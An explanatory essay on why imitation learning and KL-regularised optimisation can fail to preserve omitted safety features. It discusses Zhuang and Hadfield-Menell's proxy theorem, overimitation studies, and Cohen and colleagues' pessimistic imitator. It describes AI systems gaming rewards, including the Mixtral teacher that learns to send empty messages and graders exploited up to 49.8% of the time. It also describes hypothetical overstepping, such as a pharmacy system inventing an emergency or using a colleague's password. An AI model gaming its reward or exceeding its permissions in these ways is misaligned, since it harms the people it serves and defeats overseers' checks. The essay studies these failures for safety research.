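Here φ stands for the features on the engineer's list, ψ is one she left out, and v measures how much it matters. If the imitator matches the driver's average for every listed feature, the first part is the same for both of them. The difference between their rewards is then

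v × (driver's average of ψ − imitator's average of ψ)

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits only the first part. If ψ lies between 0 and 1, the imitator can fall short by as much as v, and more recordings won't reduce that shortfall while the list of features stays the same.

How badly a system handles a feature left off the list depends on how it was trained. Suppose a driving system's list covers journey time and collisions but omits the gap to the car in front, and nobody brakes hard during training, so tailgating never causes a collision. An imitator that ignores the gap might choose at random among gaps of one, two, three, four or five car lengths. If only the shortest counts as tailgating, it would tailgate on a fifth of its trips. A system trained to minimise journey time would tailgate on every trip if that saved even a second.

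### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* names this tendency of optimisers to choose extreme solutions that nobody intended. In one example, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the machine floods the building. Limiting the score to "full" or "not full" doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some variables tends to set the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Ambiguity alone would produce a mixture of good and bad interpretations, but an optimiser systematically selects the extreme ones.

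In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about what happens to features left out of a robot's objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's objective, called the proxy, includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

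If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute.

One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of these four values. The squares of the values cannot sum to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no value can fall below zero.

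| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well at first, but its last 1% of improvement uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every possible pair of attributes in the proxy.

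The main theorem applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. For any level of utility, the robot will then end up below it if the minimum of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for any optimisation method that keeps improving the proxy towards its highest possible value.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that only matches a person's averages, because such a system gains nothing by going beyond them. It is relevant when someone infers a reward from demonstrations and then optimises it. jessicat raised this concern about selective imitation. Her proposal included an imitator that models a person as a noisy reward-seeker, and she hoped that errors in this model would not lead to edge instantiation.

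Suppose an imitator infers that a driver values each minute saved at half a unit of reward. Between two routes that differ by two minutes, it picks the faster one with odds of e¹ to 1, or about 73% of the time, as she does. Then it meets its first motorway jam, where driving on the empty hard shoulder would save ten minutes. The odds are now e⁵ to 1, so it takes the hard shoulder more than 99% of the time. Its model fitted every recording, but none included a jam.

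Small errors in an inferred reward can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the inferred reward slightly rewards an intermediate step towards a goal. The policy that maximises this reward stays at that step and never pursues the goal. Similarly, an imitator that mistook the driver's fuel stops for something she enjoyed might stay at a petrol station instead of driving on to her destination.

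Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain for the person. The person can also keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This provably helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

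Nobody can list every unmentioned attribute, so holding them all constant is difficult. Copying a person closely has a similar effect, since it leaves most attributes roughly as people leave them.

### The case for copying everything

Cohen and Hutter make a broader version of this argument in their November 2025 article in *AI Magazine*. They argue that training a system to maximise a reward makes it as competent as possible, and that a more powerful optimiser finds more extreme solutions. Training an imitator also involves powerful optimisation, but more of it makes the system more human, because the target is to be indistinguishable from a human, which they consider safe in itself.

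Selective imitation weakens this argument because the imitator has to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator only in the listed respects, and many dangerous systems could do that. The argument also requires a safe demonstrator. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that an imitator that copies another AI model can pick up hidden preferences from it.

We don't need to copy everything if we already know enough about the reward. Joshi and colleagues give the extreme case in which every answer is equally good. A learner that knows this can perform perfectly without demonstrations, even though it couldn't learn to reproduce one particular person's choices from any number of them. But an engineer who has overlooked a safety feature doesn't know enough about the reward.

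Psychologists have studied a similar choice in children and chimpanzees. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used a puzzle box with a reward inside. A demonstrator first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the reward. Some boxes were opaque, but the transparent ones let observers see that the first step achieved nothing.

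The experimenters tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Those that saw the opaque box first made a median of 59% of their tool insertions into the useless hole, which fell to 6% with the clear box. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the useless hole, and still did so with the opaque box. Sixteen children aged three and four copied the pointless step with both boxes, even though the experimenter left the room while they tried.

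Copying without understanding can be sensible. If a step takes two seconds and leaving out a necessary one would waste an hour, copying it is worthwhile when the chance that it matters is more than 1 in 1,800. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes a theory that unselective copying lets children quickly learn conventions and rituals whose purpose isn't visible. On another account, "copy-all, refine later", people copy everything first and drop unnecessary steps as they gain experience. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports results consistent with indiscriminate copying in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment.

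Researchers disagree about why children copy unnecessary actions. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children come to believe the pointless steps are part of how the object works, and often can't help copying them even under time pressure or after a direct warning. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that children who copied an unnecessary action afterwards rated it sillier than the other children did, which suggests a social motive. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, warn that experiments differ too much in tasks, scoring and procedures to support broad conclusions.

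So the experiments don't establish that evolution favoured copying everything. But an engineer deciding which driving habits to discard usually faces something like an opaque box, because she can see that the driver arrived safely but not which habits would have prevented an accident on another day. If there are millions of habits, copying them also takes more effort than copying a two-second tap, which was Dai's worry.

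### Learning to plan before learning when to stop

David Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that even a system trained to copy everything might become dangerous. People plan, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan too, but not in exactly the way people do. A person might look only a certain number of steps ahead, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, and the imitator might learn to plan without these limits.

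Suppose the driver never plans more than an hour ahead, and all her recorded trips take twenty minutes. A model that includes this limit and one that omits it make the same predictions on these trips. The model without the limit is simpler, so a learner that favours simple explanations would choose it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data. People's limits show up almost everywhere in that data, so a model that plans like a human in most contexts and perfectly in a few would be unnecessarily complicated. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make any small change to its model that would explain the data better.

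In an online exchange, Krueger called a version of this reply a very good argument, but he wasn't sure that it applied to neural networks. He imagined a network that learns in sudden steps. It might learn that people plan before it learns the particular shortcuts and restrictions they use, and it could be dangerous in between. He had acknowledged from the start that an imitator's mistakes might be harmless, and that designers might be able to exclude models that plan.

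Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong for an imitator trained on a wide range of behaviour, but selective imitation can remove the evidence the reply depends on. Suppose a customer's medicine is out of stock. The pharmacist rings two other branches, finds nothing, and asks the customer to come back on Monday. An engineer who scores only whether customers get their medicine would treat giving up after two calls as a defect, but it is evidence that the pharmacist doesn't pursue the goal by every available means. A system that had learned only the goal might invent an emergency to get another customer's supply, or use a colleague's password to change the order.

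Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "a bit lazy", and in the exchange Cohen said the purpose of imitating humans was to produce a planner like this. His opponents worry that an imitator might lose this laziness, so both sides have a reason to preserve it. But most of the tests in the previous sections would classify laziness, caution and modest aims as irrelevant, because they seldom improve a score and often lower it.

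Laziness sometimes prevents harm, but it can also cause it, as when a driver rolls through stop signs to save effort. Ideally, an imitator would copy people's reluctance to take extreme measures without copying their reluctance to make routine checks, but no simple list of features separates the two.

### Optimising while staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models usually want more than imitation, so they take a middle course. They first train an imitator, π₀, and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximises

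average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the imitator. The solution, as *GARDO* (2025) writes it, multiplies the imitator's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

Features that don't affect the reward stay about as common as they were in the imitator, as in maximum-entropy imitation with a behavioural clone as the default. The penalty therefore does part of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy requires, without anyone having to list what to protect.

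The protection is weaker for features that slightly reduce the reward. Suppose the imitation pharmacist includes a warning about alcohol in 90% of its messages, and messages without the warning score 0.5 higher because customers prefer short ones. After reinforcement learning, the warning appears in 85% of messages if β = 1, but in only 6% if β = 0.1.

For a new policy to always do something that the imitator does with probability p, its KL divergence from the imitator must be at least −ln p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the new policy always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations. No finite limit allows an action that the imitator would never take, because the divergence would be infinite.

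Cohen and colleagues show that this feature makes KL divergence safer than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the imitator is perfect. So if maximising the reward is dangerous, the limit allows dangerous actions to become more likely.

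### When the imitator is only approximate

Real imitators are uncertain, so they give some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the pharmacist never recommends more than 4,000 milligrams, but the imitator does 1% of the time. Using this imitator to predict her adds only 0.01 nats of loss per answer. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the pharmacist. A policy that always recommends an overdose has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

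The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator with a great deal of data. Their imitator considers every computer program that might be generating the person's behaviour and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
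2. There is another program that behaves identically until some event E that has never happened before, and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The extra instructions take Δ bits, so the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data has changed that ratio.
5. When E happens, a policy can switch to pursuing reward at a cost of about Δ bits, and stay within that total for the rest of its life.

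Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event E and the target reward level, plus a constant for the search procedure. It doesn't depend on how well the person behaves. If Δ is 100, a lifetime budget of 100 bits permits the switch, even if every human in the training data would be horrified by what follows.

More data helps very little. It makes some events familiar, but new events that are easy to describe keep occurring, such as the first hailstorm during a bank holiday. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

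No real language model considers every program, so the researchers also ran an experiment. An open language model, Mixtral, played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. The researchers trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were as the reward. They limited the teacher's divergence from the original Mixtral to a fixed budget for the whole conversation.

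With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of this budget in the first few messages, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed to use the empty-message strategy only some of the time.

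The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Another language model rated the original teacher better than the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat one in 85%.

With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent in longer ones. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence as well as the average per token.

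A silent teacher is far from catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test every step of the theory. In the theorem, the dangerous behaviour is simple *because* it maximises the reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that optimisation can produce behaviour that would rarely appear in samples from the imitator alone. This gives some support to Cohen and Hutter's preference for imitation without further optimisation.

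### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, rather than the average across those models. Suppose three models of the pharmacist give an overdose probabilities of 0, 1% and 2%. An equally weighted average is 1%, so a policy with a budget of 5 nats could recommend an overdose every time. The pessimistic probability is 0, so a policy with any finite budget could never recommend one.

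The new principle, in short, is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is then also within that budget of the person.

The lowest probabilities that the plausible models assign to each action usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help, as in Cohen and Hutter's 2022 theorem. An AI assistant built this way for a pharmacist would refer a customer to her when the plausible models disagreed about what she would say.

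Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the full set of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

### What newer methods change

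Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on the practical difficulty of choosing how strong the penalty should be. *MONA* (2025) notes that this is especially hard when overseers can't detect reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward at the expense of the intended goal.

Sometimes no penalty strength stops reward hacking while still allowing improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a related penalty on moving away from a known safe policy. When the best behaviour was very different from the safe policy, a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking often stopped the improvement too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a penalty exploited its grader up to 49.8% of the time. A strong KL penalty suppressed this but also kept the model's accuracy within three points of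 its starting value.

The same paper describes a more selective penalty. The researchers trained the model with one instruction at the start of its prompts and penalised changes only in its responses to the default instruction. This suppressed the hacking and kept the gain in accuracy.

Other researchers have tried to do without the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, on the theory that the reward is more accurate for such policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator, because reward models tend to overrate unfamiliar responses. Removing the KL penalty improved the policy when it was trained with this pessimistic reward, but made it worse when it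 was trained with an ordinary learned reward.

These results weaken the case for staying close to an imitator as a defence against reward hacking. They have less bearing on omitted precautions, because leaving out a precaution often looks ordinary. If 10% of the imitation pharmacist's messages already lack the warning about alcohol, always dropping it adds only 2.3 nats of KL divergence per message. A pessimistic reward model would be unlikely to score such messages lower, since its training data would contain many like them. And if the imitator never learned the pharmacist's warning about a rare drug interaction, staying close to the imitator won't make the system give that warning.
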